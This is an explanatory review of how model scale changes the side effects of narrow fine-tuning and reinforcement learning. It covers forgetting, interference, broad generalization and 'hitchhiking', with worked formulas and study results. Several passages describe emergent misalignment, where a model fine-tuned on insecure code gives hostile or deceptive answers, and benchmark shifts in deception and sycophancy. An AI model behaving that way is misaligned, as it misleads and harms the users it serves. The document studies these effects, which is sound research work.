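# Model size and the breadth of side effects from narrow training

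## Narrow training and its side effects

A large language model is a neural network that gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Small research models have a few million parameters, and leading models have more than a trillion. Developers pretrain a model on a very large body of text, then train it further on much less data to follow instructions or solve problems. *Narrow training* is further training on one limited task or type of example, such as arithmetic word problems or answers to medical questions.

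Narrow training adjusts the same parameters that produce the model's answers to everything else, so a model trained only on arithmetic may also translate worse, write more tersely, or flatter its users more. A *side effect* is a change in behaviour on inputs outside the narrow task, measured against the model before training or against a comparison model. The best-known case is *emergent misalignment*. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts how Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code alone, after which the model gave harmful answers to prompts unrelated to programming.

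Researchers often study these effects in small models because large ones are expensive to train, so it matters whether the effects grow or shrink with size. Their results conflict, partly because the experiments measure different kinds of side effect and partly because "larger" has several meanings.

### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce given example answers. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, write its loss, the quantity that training makes smaller, as

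$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim \pi_\beta}\big[\log \pi(y\mid x)\big]$$

Here x is a prompt from the dataset D, y is an example answer from an outside source π_β, and π(y | x) is the probability the model gives y. The loss falls as the example answers become more probable. Each training step moves the parameters a short distance in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, and the *learning rate*, η, controls how far they move.

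Full fine-tuning adjusts every parameter. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves each original weight matrix W fixed and trains a small addition to it:

$$W' = W + \gamma BA$$

B is a tall, thin matrix, A is a short, wide one, and γ is a constant. The *rank* is the number of columns in B. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-1 addition to it needs only 8,192. Freezing W does not by itself protect the model's other abilities, because the model uses the product BA on every prompt, including those unrelated to the training.

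*LoRA Without Regret*, a set of experiments by the AI company Thinking Machines, found that LoRA matches full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized supervised datasets but falls behind once the data exceed what the added matrices can hold. Whether LoRA also causes less forgetting is less settled. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman and colleagues, 2024) found that LoRA better preserved performance outside the target domain, but at standard low ranks it also learned substantially less, which could have fully explained the difference. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) compared models that had learned the new task equally well and still found less forgetting with LoRA, though not always. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite in a 205-million-parameter model fine-tuned on mathematics, where LoRA learned less and forgot more.

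Using a fixed rank complicates comparisons across model sizes. The number of added parameters grows in proportion to a matrix's width, while the matrix itself grows with the square of its width. Rank 32 is therefore a proportionally smaller intervention in a wide model than in a narrow one.

Reinforcement learning (RL) supplies no example answers. The model writes several answers to each prompt, a grader scores them, and the update makes answers that score above average more likely and the rest less likely. In policy-gradient RL, the usual form for language models, the loss is

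$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim \pi}\big[A(x,y)\,\log \pi(y\mid x)\big]$$

The answers y now come from the model itself, and the *advantage* A(x, y) is an answer's reward relative to the other answers to the same prompt. Suppose the model writes eight answers, and the two correct ones get a reward of 1 while the other six get 0. The average reward is 0.25, so each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one has −0.25. Many RL runs also subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) writes the penalized reward as r(x, y) − λ·KL, where the KL divergence measures how far the trained model's output probabilities have moved from the starting model's, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

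Thinking Machines estimates that a graded answer in RL supplies only about one bit of information, however long the answer is, so a run of 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 answers each supplies about 320,000 bits. Even a rank-1 LoRA on Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, has 3 million trainable numbers, and in Thinking Machines' experiments rank 1 was enough to match full fine-tuning in RL.

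RL can also do less damage to old abilities than supervised fine-tuning. Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter model, on mathematics, science questions and tool use, trying dozens of settings for each method. As accuracy on the new task rose under RL, scores on unrelated benchmarks hardly changed. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar accuracy but clearly lowered those scores. A version of RL that learns only from correct answers behaved like ordinary RL, while an offline method that penalizes wrong answers written by another model behaved like supervised fine-tuning. These results suggest that RL preserves old abilities better because the model trains on its own answers, which keeps each update close to what it already does.

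The same experiments tested what predicts forgetting. The KL divergence from the original model, measured on the new task alone, accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting in a small image classifier and 71 per cent in the language models. Three measures of how far the weights had moved predicted forgetting much less well, accounting for between 34 and 58 per cent of the variation in the classifier. Some large movements did no damage while some small ones did, so side effects depend heavily on the direction in which training moves the parameters.

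### Why a change on one prompt reaches another

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, use the term *learning dynamics* for the way that learning one example changes a model's predictions on others. A single formula covers the effect of one small step. Let the training update on some prompt x be ηu, where u is the direction of movement, and let b be any behaviour on another prompt x′. Then

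$$\Delta \log \pi(b\mid x') \;\approx\; \eta\,\big\langle u,\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi(b\mid x')\big\rangle$$

The ∇ term on the right is the gradient of log π(b | x′), the direction of change in the parameters θ that increases the probability of b fastest. The angle brackets denote an inner product, which multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds the results. In supervised fine-tuning, u is the gradient of log π(y | x) for the example answer y. In RL, u is the average of such gradients over the model's own answers, each weighted by its advantage. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, derives the supervised case from a first-order Taylor expansion, whose error shrinks with the square of the learning rate.

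Suppose a model has three parameters, the learning rate is 0.1, and a step on a Python exercise gives u = (2, 1, 0).

| Other prompt | Behaviour b | Gradient for b | Inner product with u | Change in log-probability | Probability of b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JavaScript exercise | Code checks for empty input | (1, 1, 1) | 2 + 1 + 0 = 3 | +0.3 | 2% → 2.7% |
| Request for a poem | Poem rhymes | (1, −2, 3) | 2 − 2 + 0 = 0 | 0 | 40% → 40% |
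| Danish sentence | Correct translation | (−1, 0, 2) | −2 + 0 + 0 = −2 | −0.2 | 50% → 41% |

The JavaScript exercise is the related prompt, and some of the Python lesson carries over to it. The poem, the unrelated prompt, depends on both of the parameters that changed, but the effects of those changes on it cancel. Shared parameters make a side effect possible, and the angle between the gradients determines whether one occurs and in which direction. In a real model, a single training step changes very little. Over thousands of steps, a small inner product between the gradients adds up if it keeps the same sign and mostly cancels out if its sign keeps changing.

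Ren illustrates this with handwritten digits. After one exaggerated training step on an image of a "4", the network assigns more probability to the label "4" when given a similar-looking "9", but its prediction for a "0" hardly changes. For language models, Ren and Sutherland suggest that the same process may strengthen certain hallucinations, in which a model answers question A with phrases or facts from an answer it learned for question B.

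Perfect isolation between prompts is probably rare in language models. Tomihari measured the cosine similarity between the internal feature vectors that each of two models produces for different texts. This measure is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average was 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B. These vectors determine only part of the inner product, since the gradients of the lower layers also contribute, but that part is well away from zero.

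For RL, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, use a version that adds up the influence of all N training prompts:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log \pi(b\mid x') = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\operatorname{Cov}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[r(x,y),\;\big\langle \nabla_\theta\log\pi(b\mid x'),\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y\mid x)\big\rangle\Big]$$

Behaviour b becomes more likely on x′ when the answers rewarded on other prompts tend to be those whose gradients point the same way as the gradient of b on x′. If x′ is a training prompt, one term of the sum comes from training on x′ itself and the rest come from other prompts. Otherwise, the whole change comes from other prompts. If every prompt had its own parameters, all the cross-prompt terms would be zero.

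Li and colleagues built that separated model as a control. Their task was 64 single-digit multiplication problems, with a grader that wrongly accepted one incorrect answer per problem, and they varied how many problems shared the same incorrect answer. They measured how much of the probability on accepted answers went to the incorrect one. In a small transformer with shared parameters, this share started at 0.128 and ended at 0.025 when each incorrect answer was accepted on only one problem, and at 0.160 when all 64 problems accepted the same one. The ten runs behind the 0.160 figure ranged from 0.02 to 0.56, so its exact value means little, but the trend is firmer. The share rose by about 0.018 with each doubling in the number of problems, compared with 0.003 in the model with separate parameters. Both models had the same grader and starting behaviour, so parameter sharing accounts for the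 difference.

### Four kinds of side effect

Suppose a company uses RL to train an assistant to solve Python exercises, rewarding code that passes a set of tests. Every few hundred steps, the company adds a batch of questions about an obscure branch of chemistry, which the assistant could not answer before.

- *Forgetting* is the loss of an ability that the model had before the narrow training. The assistant used to translate Danish well and now makes mistakes.
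- *Interference* is a training update for one task undoing or weakening what the model has learned for another. The assistant improves after each chemistry batch and slips back during the Python steps that follow, so it never masters the chemistry.
- *Broad generalization* is the application of a narrow lesson to inputs that the training never covered. Checking for awkward inputs earned reward in Python, and the assistant now lists exceptions and special cases when someone asks about a rental contract.
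- *Hitchhiking* is a behaviour that did not itself earn reward becoming more common because it shares parameters with one that did. The assistant flatters people who ask for personal advice, although none of its Python answers contained any flattery to reward.

Forgetting and interference overlap but differ. Interference is the effect of one update on another task, and it corresponds to a negative inner product. Forgetting is an outcome, found by comparing the model before and after training. The chemistry case is interference without forgetting, since the assistant had no chemistry knowledge to lose. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) shows the same pattern in narrow networks, which briefly learned a rare task each time it appeared and lost it while training on common ones. Studies also measure forgetting differently. Shenfeld and colleagues count a drop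 in scores on unrelated benchmarks, whereas Marek and colleagues define forgetting as a change in the model's outputs on earlier data, which can occur well before any score drops.

Broad generalization and hitchhiking both come from positive inner products. Broad generalization spreads a behavior that earned reward on the training prompts, such as checking for special cases, while hitchhiking spreads one that never earned reward on them, such as flattery.

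Emergent misalignment is close to this border. When a model trained on insecure code gives hostile financial advice, it may be applying the same lesson in a new setting, if the training taught it to act against the user, or showing a separate behaviour that developed alongside the lesson, if the training taught only a bad coding habit. The behaviour looks the same in both cases. Emergent misalignment from supervised fine-tuning, where there is no reward, counts here as broad generalization.

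*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) uses "hitchhiking" more broadly, for any trait that the reward does not explicitly target but that rises or falls as training shifts probability between answers. For example, wordiness hitchhikes if correct answers happen to be longer than wrong ones, because rewarding correctness then makes the model wordier. This can happen even when prompts share no parameters. The paper's first demonstration uses a simple table of 512 prompts with 16 possible answers each, and the unrewarded trait rises whenever it correlates with quality. Hitchhiking in the narrower sense defined above requires shared parameters, and it can raise a behaviour that appears in none of the rewarded answers.

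Side effects can also be beneficial. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) uses RL to reward beneficial traits directly, and reports that the good behaviour carries over to other domains, other kinds of tests and adversarial prompts.

### Breadth and size of effect

A model may behave badly before anyone fine-tunes it, and fine-tuning on good answers also changes a model. Measuring side effects well therefore requires comparing the trained model with both the original model and a *matched control*, which is trained identically on the same kind of prompts but with sound answers. Domingues and colleagues make both comparisons in EMERGE, a benchmark that tests for eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Twelve of their thirteen training datasets have a matched control,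 and the controls' behaviour changed very little. The researchers also discard test prompts from the training domain, so that complying with a request for malware, for example, does not count as a side effect of training on insecure code.

It also matters how the changes are added up. The *breadth* of a side effect is the number of kinds of unrelated input and behaviour it reaches, and its size is how large the effect is on any one of them. For example, narrow training might raise the rate of one behaviour by 40 percentage points in model A and leave seven others unchanged, but raise all eight by 5 points in model B.

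| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change in one behaviour | 40 points | 5 points |
| Average change over the eight | 5 points | 5 points |
| Behaviours that changed by at least 2 points | 1 | 8 |
| Behaviours that changed by at least 10 points | 1 | 0 |

A has the more severe single failure, but the lesson spread further in B, so which is more affected depends on the reader's concern. The average does not distinguish them. A count of changed behaviours depends on the threshold for counting a change. With a noisy test that misses 5-point changes, the lesson would appear to have spread further in A.

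Real models differ in the same way. Domingues and colleagues express each change as a share of the room left for the behaviour to get worse:

$$\Delta_b = \frac{r_b(\text{after}) - r_b(\text{before})}{1 - r_b(\text{before})}$$

where r_b is the rate of behaviour b. Averaged over the thirteen datasets, Gemma-4-31B shifted by 0.425 on deception and by no more than 0.066 on anything else. Qwen3-32B shifted on all eight behaviours, from 0.053 on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks to 0.334 on deception. By the average, Qwen3-32B was more than twice as affected, at 0.197 against 0.079. By deception alone, Gemma-4-31B was the worse of the two. The models have almost the same number of parameters, so scale cannot account for the difference in pattern.

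The choice of formula matters here because deception was already common before the training, with rates between 46 and 70 per cent depending on the model. From a starting rate of 50 per cent, a shift of 0.425 means a rise of about 21 percentage points, to 71 per cent. That is a large rise, but readers may take "0.425" to mean a larger one.

Most work on emergent misalignment has reported a single number, the share of bad answers to a short list of open-ended questions. That number tracks the average across the eight behaviours well but hides differences between them. Domingues and colleagues found 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on the eight standard questions. In the typical pair, the largest difference on any one behaviour was 0.28, four times what measurement noise would produce. When they trained their eight models on insecure code, the average score on those questions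 was 0.00, even though discrimination had shifted by 0.18. They trained each model only once on each dataset, so some of these differences may be due to chance in training. Still, two studies of model size could reach opposite conclusions from the same models if one used a single rate and the other measured each behaviour separately.

### What "larger" can mean

*Scale* here means the number of parameters unless stated otherwise, but that number can be ambiguous. In a dense model such as Llama-3.1-8B, every token passes through all 8 billion parameters. A mixture-of-experts model divides much of its network into separate blocks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. Qwen3-30B-A3B has about 30 billion parameters in total, of which about 3 billion are active for any one token. It is nearly four times as large as the Llama model by total parameters but less than half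 as large by active ones. This distinction could matter for side effects because an expert that isn't used for a prompt has a zero gradient on that prompt and adds nothing to the inner product.

"Larger" can also refer to training data. Huang and colleagues start from the standard scaling formula for a model's loss on its pretraining text:

$$L(N,D) = L_0 + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

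N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, L₀ the loss that no model can avoid, and A, B, α and β are constants. Because N and D appear in separate terms, a large model pretrained briefly can reach the same loss as a smaller one pretrained for longer. But the two are not interchangeable in their influence on side effects. Marek and colleagues found that among models with equal pretraining loss, those with more parameters forgot less. They also found that among models of the same size, those pretrained longer forgot more.

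Within a model family, size and the amount of training data per parameter often vary together. If a developer pretrains every model in a family on 10 trillion tokens, a 1-billion-parameter model gets 10,000 tokens per parameter and a 100-billion-parameter model gets 100. The smaller model is then also closer to the limit of what it can store, so comparing the two models cannot show whether a difference between them comes from size or from closeness to that limit.

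People use "larger" loosely to mean more capable. Within a model family, capability usually rises with parameter count, but newer generations also use new data and training recipes. Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-4-31B, for example, differ in size, data and training recipe.

### Two opposed expectations about scale

Larger models can be expected to show fewer side effects because they have more capacity. Huang and colleagues argue that a wide network can fit its common tasks so well that little error remains on them. The updates for those tasks then become weak and stop overwriting what the network has learned about rare ones. Marek and colleagues similarly argue that a model near its storage capacity has to lose old information to store new information. In the formula, more capacity should bring the inner products between unrelated tasks closer to zero, so training on one task should affect the others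 less.

There is also good reason to expect the reverse, that side effects broaden as models grow. A more capable model may represent what different situations have in common, such as whether an answer is careful or whether it serves the person asking. Training that shifts such a feature shifts it on every prompt where the feature plays a part, whatever the subject. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* cites evidence that emergent misalignment works through high-level features that span many domains, and relies on the same idea to spread good behaviour. If these features become stronger with scale, the inner products between prompts that look unrelated should grow. For example, a large model trained on insecure code might learn to treat people badly, while a small one might only learn bad coding habits.

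## Forgetting in small and large models

Researchers have known since the late 1980s that a neural network trained on one task and then on another can lose most of its skill at the first. They call this *catastrophic forgetting*. If extra capacity protects larger models from side effects, the protection should be easiest to see in forgetting, which can be measured by comparing test scores before and after training.

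### Image models of different sizes

Early evidence that larger models forget less came from image classifiers. In *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer (2022) trained three vision transformers with 5.7 to 86.7 million parameters and five ResNets, an older design, with 14 to 62.6 million. They pretrained each model on about 14 million labelled images, then fine-tuned it on two tasks in turn. Task A was to tell apart five kinds of object, such as aeroplanes, cats and deer, and task B used five other kinds, such as dogs, frogs and ships.

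A model that barely learns task B will also barely forget task A, so the researchers trained each model on task B at several learning rates and tracked its accuracy on both tasks. This showed the best accuracy on A that each model could reach at a given accuracy on B. The smallest transformer lost about 6.5 points of accuracy on task A while learning task B, and the largest lost less than half a point. In earlier work on the same images, a small ResNet lost close to 40 points, and it still lost 5 with examples from task A mixed into the training on task B.

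Larger models forgot less only if they were pretrained. Ramasesh and colleagues also trained ResNets from scratch, and stopped fine-tuning the pretrained ones early so that both groups were equally accurate on task A. The models trained from scratch then forgot far more, and the large ones did no better than the small ones.

To look for a reason, the researchers compared the feature vectors that a model produces for images of different classes. For the vectors a₁, a₂, … of one class and b₁, b₂, … of another, the overlap is

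$$S_{AB}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\langle a_i,b_j\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\langle a_i,a_j\rangle^2\;\sum_{i,j}\langle b_i,b_j\rangle^2}}$$

The overlap is 0 when every vector of one class is orthogonal to every vector of the other, and 1 when the two sets are identical. Between classes from different tasks, it averaged 0.907 in a 42.5-million-parameter ResNet trained from scratch and 0.466 in the pretrained version. Overlap fell with size among pretrained models, but neither overlap nor forgetting showed a clear trend with size among models trained from scratch. This match between overlap and forgetting is suggestive, since less overlap should mean less interference between updates, but it is only a correlation. Earlier work by the same group found that forgetting was worst at intermediate overlap, so a drop from high to intermediate overlap would not necessarily reduce forgetting.

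The near-perfect retention also applied only to task A, which the models had just learned. Their original ability, sorting images into the thousands of pretraining categories, suffered much more:

| Model | Parameters | Accuracy after pretraining | After fine-tuning on everyday objects | After fine-tuning on house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest transformer | 5.7M | 27.2% | 18.6% | 0.9% |
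| Largest transformer | 86.7M | 47.7% | 43.0% | 30.2% |
| Smallest ResNet | 14.0M | 37.9% | 12.3% | 0.0% |
| Largest ResNet | 62.6M | 44.6% | 20.8% | 0.3% |

Among the transformers, the larger model kept more by any measure. The ResNets are harder to rank after the training on house numbers, because both lost over 99 per cent of their original scores. The larger one lost more points, 44.3 compared with 37.9, because it started with a higher score.

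### Language models that forgot more as they grew

Ramasesh and colleagues ran one preliminary test on language models with 57 million to 8.6 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on film reviews and then for longer on Wikipedia. The best combined accuracy on the two rose with model size. This is weak evidence about forgetting, because a larger model would score higher on both even if it forgot as much as a smaller one.

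A year later, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023) reported the opposite trend in language models in *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned BLOOMZ, a family of multilingual models, at 1.1, 1.7, 3 and 7.1 billion parameters on five tasks in a row: simplifying text, replying with empathy, writing questions, writing explanations and writing headlines. After each task they tested general knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension. They measured forgetting as the average drop over the five stages, as a percentage of the starting score. Forgetting of general knowledge rose with model size, from 9.5 per cent in the smallest model to 10.7, 14.6 and 18.4 per cent in the larger ones.

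A possible explanation, which Luo and colleagues noticed, is that the larger models started with higher scores and all four ended at about the same level, close to random guessing. The knowledge test has four options per question, so guessing scores 25 per cent. The 1.1-billion-parameter model fell from 27.2 to 23.8, and the 7.1-billion-parameter model fell from 33.1 to 25.6. The smaller model lost everything it had above the guessing rate, and the larger one lost 92 per cent. Because both ended so near the guessing rate, the test can hardly show which forgot more, and the size of each drop mainly reflects the model's starting score.

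Reading comprehension is more informative because the models' final scores were further above the guessing rate, which is 25 per cent on that test too. The last column below shows the share lost after subtracting 25 from both scores.

| BLOOMZ model | Score before | Score after | Points lost | Share of score lost | Share of above-chance score lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1B | 36.8 | 27.3 | 9.5 | 26% | 81% |
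| 1.7B | 42.7 | 30.1 | 12.6 | 29% | 71% |
| 3B | 48.3 | 31.4 | 16.9 | 35% | 73% |
| 7.1B | 48.8 | 33.1 | 15.7 | 32% | 66% |

The 7.1-billion-parameter model lost more points than the smallest model, but a smaller share of its above-chance score. Luo and colleagues divided the loss by the raw starting score, which understates the smallest model's forgetting because guessing alone could earn about two thirds of that model's starting score. Subtracting the score expected from guessing corrects for this. In reasoning, where the number of options varies between tests, a rough version of the same correction gives losses of about 50, 29, 47 and 44 per cent from the smallest model to the largest, which shows no trend.

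Developers can use the number of points lost to judge how much worse the product has become, but the share of the original score lost is the better guide to whether size protects what a model knows. Neither measure shows the final score, which was still higher for the largest BLOOMZ model than for the smallest on all three kinds of test.

Training history could also matter more than size. Alpaca-7B is LLaMA-7B after general instruction training, and the two models began with similar scores. After Luo and colleagues trained both on the five tasks, forgetting of general knowledge was 34.6 per cent for LLaMA and 18.1 per cent for Alpaca, a wider gap than the one between the smallest and largest BLOOMZ models.

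### Counting what each model had to lose

A later study, *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025), built the correction for guessing into its measure. It used twelve public benchmarks to compare almost 30 published models with the checkpoints their developers had started from. It counted the questions that a model answered correctly before the further training and wrongly after it. An average score hides many of these losses because gains on other questions cancel them out.

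Some of the switches are only lucky guesses that did not repeat. Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows an answer or picks at random among k options. If its accuracy is a, its lucky guesses then make up (1 − a)/(k − 1) of all questions. Subtracting the switches that luck alone would produce gives

$$F_{\text{true}}=\max\!\left(F-\frac{(1-a_{\text{pre}})(1-a_{\text{post}})}{k-1},\;0\right),\qquad F_{\max}=\frac{k\,a_{\text{pre}}-1}{k-1}$$

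where F is the share of questions that went from right to wrong, and F_max is the share that the model truly knew beforehand.

Suppose a model scores 70 per cent on a four-option test both before and after training, but 12 per cent of the questions went from right to wrong. Before training, it guessed wrong on 30 per cent of the questions, so it should have guessed right on 10 per cent and known the other 60. Lucky guesses account for 3 of the 12 percentage points (0.10 × 0.30). The other 9 points are real forgetting, equal to 15 per cent of what the model knew, even though its average score did not change.

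Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba, gives the clearest comparison of model sizes. Each cell below shows how much the model forgot, the most it could have forgotten, and the first as a share of the second.

| Training | 3B | 7B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | 8.5 of 50.2 (17%) | 8.2 of 58.6 (14%) | 8.0 of 69.7 (11%) | 6.7 of 72.3 (9%) |
| Further pretraining on code | 6.8 of 50.9 (13.4%) | 7.6 of 60.4 (12.6%) | 8.0 of 71.8 (11.1%) | 6.4 of 74.6 (8.6%) |
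| Instruction tuning after the code training | 13.0 of 48.2 (27%) | 10.9 of 57.6 (19%) | 8.9 of 66.2 (13%) | 8.4 of 72.2 (12%) |
| Fine-tuning on a small set of reasoning examples | not tested | 7.7 of 62.1 (12%) | 5.3 of 71.3 (7%) | 3.9 of 74.3 (5%) |

In all four rows, the share of knowledge lost falls with each increase in model size. The trend is less clear when the loss is measured in points. After training on code, the 14-billion-parameter model lost 8.0 points and the 3-billion-parameter model lost 6.8, although the larger model lost a smaller share of its knowledge.

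Averages over many subjects can still hide exceptions. On the group of questions that Harmon and colleagues label "knowledge", the 3-billion-parameter model lost 14 per cent of its performance after instruction tuning, the 14-billion-parameter model 30 per cent and the 32-billion-parameter model 22 per cent. That group mixes general facts with object counting and children's stories, so the larger models' greater losses may come from something other than forgotten facts.

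A model that answers wrongly after training may also still have the knowledge. Harmon and colleagues found that models trained on code sometimes put the answer inside a program, or replied with a number when the test asked for a letter. The code models in the table seemed to forget a great deal when the researchers asked questions in a chat format, but much less when the prompt began with worked examples. Part of larger models' advantage could therefore come from following the requested format more reliably.

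Harmon and colleagues found no single factor, including size, that explained the results for models that developers had fine-tuned on large reasoning datasets. Of two models trained heavily on code reasoning, the one with 7 billion parameters lost 28 per cent of its knowledge and the one with 14 billion lost 21 per cent. The larger model still forgot a greater share than most of the small models in the table, so heavy training on narrow data can outweigh the effect of doubling a model's size.

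### Parameters trained and parameters in the model

Forgetting follows a scaling law in the amount of training, which is easy to mistake for a law about model size. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (Kalajdzievski, 2024) fine-tuned only one model, Llama 2 7B chat, using LoRA at six ranks from 8 to 256. One dataset contained answers written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the other contained 100 news articles published after the model's pretraining. The paper measured forgetting as the fine-tuned model's loss on Wikipedia text when predicting the next token the original model would have chosen.

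Comparing a fine-tuned model's answers with the original's reveals changes that accuracy doesn't show. In one run on the GPT-written answers, accuracy on a science test fell only from 54.1 to 52.0 per cent, but the fine-tuned model gave the same answer as the original on just 67.2 per cent of the questions.

Forgetting followed a power law in the number of parameters trained, P, and the number of training steps, N:

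$$L_f(P,N)=s-c\left[\left(\frac{a}{P}\right)^{\alpha}+\left(\frac{b}{N}\right)^{\beta}\right]^{\rho}$$

As P or N grows, the bracket shrinks and forgetting rises towards the ceiling s. For the GPT-written answers, the fitted constants are roughly s = 0.986, c = 0.0035, a = 388,000, α = 0.035, b = 23.6, β = 0.147 and ρ = 7.69. At rank 8, which trains about 20 million parameters, the formula gives a forgetting loss of 0.71 after 50 steps and 0.86 after 200. At rank 256, which trains about 640 million, the loss after 200 steps is only 0.91. So quadrupling the number of steps added about three times as much forgetting as multiplying the number of trained parameters by 32.

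Kalajdzievski deliberately used only one base model, with about 7 billion parameters, because models of different sizes often differ in their pretraining too. P measures how much of that model fine-tuning may change, not the model's total size, and the two can have opposite effects on forgetting. Training more parameters lets fine-tuning change more of the model, while a larger model may be able to learn the new task with less forgetting. Full fine-tuning of a larger model increases both P and total size, so the law cannot predict the outcome.

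How well the model had learned the new data explained most of the variation in forgetting. A linear fit between fine-tuning loss and forgetting accounted for 94.5 per cent of the variation on the GPT-written answers and 97.4 per cent on the news articles. Kalajdzievski suggests that larger BLOOMZ models also forgot more because they learned the new task better. The scores Luo and colleagues report give this only limited support. Their 3- and 7.1-billion-parameter models finished within two points of each other on all five new tasks, yet the larger one forgot more general knowledge by their measure. The simpler explanation is that the small models started from a low baseline.

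Still, the linear relationship between learning and forgetting complicates comparisons between models of different sizes. If two models train for the same number of steps and the larger one learns more, it may forget more for that reason alone. A fair test requires training both to the same level of performance on the new task.

### Room for new material

The amount of fine-tuning data also matters. Machine translation is a convenient way to test this, because researchers can train a model on some language pairs and measure its performance on others. Liu and Niehues (2025), in *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5 at 0.5 and 7 billion parameters and M2M-124, a translation-only model, at 0.2 and 0.6 billion. They used two datasets, one with 117,000 sentence pairs and one with 54 million. Every training pair included English, and the tests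 used language pairs left out of fine-tuning, such as German to Czech.

Most models forgot little when fine-tuned on the small dataset but forgot severely on the large one, where the larger model in each family forgot less. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model forgot much less than the 0.5-billion-parameter one across the language pairs. When translating between languages that fine-tuning had covered but never paired with each other, the smaller M2M model fell from 60.5 to 53.0 on COMET, a standard score of translation quality, while the larger one improved. Liu and Niehues then fine-tuned on samples of 12,000, 120,000 and 1.2 million sentences per language pair from the large dataset, and forgetting grew with each increase. They conclude that forgetting depends on the size of the model relative to the amount of data.

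A difference in learning rates weakens the Qwen comparison. Full fine-tuning of the 7-billion-parameter model was unstable at the usual learning rate, so Liu and Niehues trained it at a fifth of the rate they used for the small model. Marek and colleagues found that lower learning rates reduce forgetting even when training continues to the same final loss, so some of the larger model's advantage may come from its lower learning rate.

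Large size also did not prevent forgetting in Llama-3-8B, one of the largest models in the study. After LoRA fine-tuning on the small dataset, its quality score on the unseen language combinations fell from 63.8 to 57.2, although even the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model forgot little on the same dataset. Having seen German only alongside English, Llama tended to answer in the wrong language, and the share of its translations in the correct language fell from 85 to 22 per cent. When Liu and Niehues wrote the training instructions in the target language instead of English, that share was 82 per cent and the quality score rose to 70.9, higher than before any fine-tuning. The model had kept its ability to translate between these languages but had picked up a habit of answering in the wrong one.

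The experiments that best isolate the effect of size use much smaller models. Marek and colleagues pretrained models on English and fine-tuned them on Spanish to a common target. They found that larger models forget less at equal pretraining loss and, with size held at 6 million parameters, that longer pretraining makes forgetting worse. Both results fit their account of capacity. By estimates they cite, a transformer can store 2 to 4 bits per parameter, so a 6-million-parameter model can hold 1.5 to 3 megabytes. After they pretrained one such model on 100 billion tokens, about 17,000 per parameter, it could improve in Spanish only by getting worse in English, whereas a model of the same size pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter could learn Spanish and keep its English.

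To keep the English, the researchers used *replay*, which mixes material from the earlier training into the new training. They had the original model generate text and penalized the fine-tuned model whenever its predictions on that text drifted. Replay reduced forgetting much more than added size did, although larger models still forgot less than smaller ones when both used replay. It also worked on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which the researchers trained to write code for hardware design. Apart from that model and one with 205 million parameters, the models they tested had at most 46 million, so the experiments are better evidence for the principle than for how strong the effect would be in a model people would use.

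Ramasesh and colleagues had found the opposite effect of pretraining. Their image models forgot less the longer they were pretrained, with no sign of a turning point. Perhaps those models still had plenty of spare capacity, so more pretraining improved their features without using it up. Ramasesh and colleagues also measured how much the models forgot of a task learned just before, whereas Marek and colleagues measured how much they forgot of the pretraining text.

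### Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning

Nearly all of this evidence comes from supervised training on outside text. RL can cause less forgetting. In experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, RL matched supervised fine-tuning on the new task and left old abilities almost intact. The RL runs had no penalty for drifting from the starting model, so the protection came from RL itself. The gap between the methods was widest in mathematics, where even small gains from supervised fine-tuning came with a sharp drop on other tasks. In science and tool use, supervised fine-tuning preserved some of the old abilities at first, then lost them quickly as accuracy on the new task neared its maximum. A 7-billion-parameter robot controller that learned to pick up a can also lost less of its older skill, opening and closing drawers, when trained with RL.

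A task usually has many acceptable solutions. Shenfeld and colleagues argue that RL tends towards solutions with a small KL divergence from the starting model, while supervised fine-tuning pulls the model towards whatever answers the dataset contains.

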